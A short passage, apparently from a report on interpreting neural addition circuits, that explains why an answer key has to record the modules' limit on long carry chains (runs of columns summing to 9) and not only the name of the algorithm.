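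An answer key for these modules also needs more detail than the name of the algorithm. All ten addition modules were right on every test problem, up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that they can fail when 5 to 8 neighbouring columns each sum to 9, as in 44444 + 55555, because a carry from the right would have to travel through all of them. About one random 30-digit problem in 4,000 contains a run of five such columns, and a run of eight is about a thousand times rarer. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore describes the modules as exact on the sealed test, not as proven for every input. A tool that reported "this circuit adds" would agree with every answer in that test but miss the limit on carries, which a correct description of the circuit would include.
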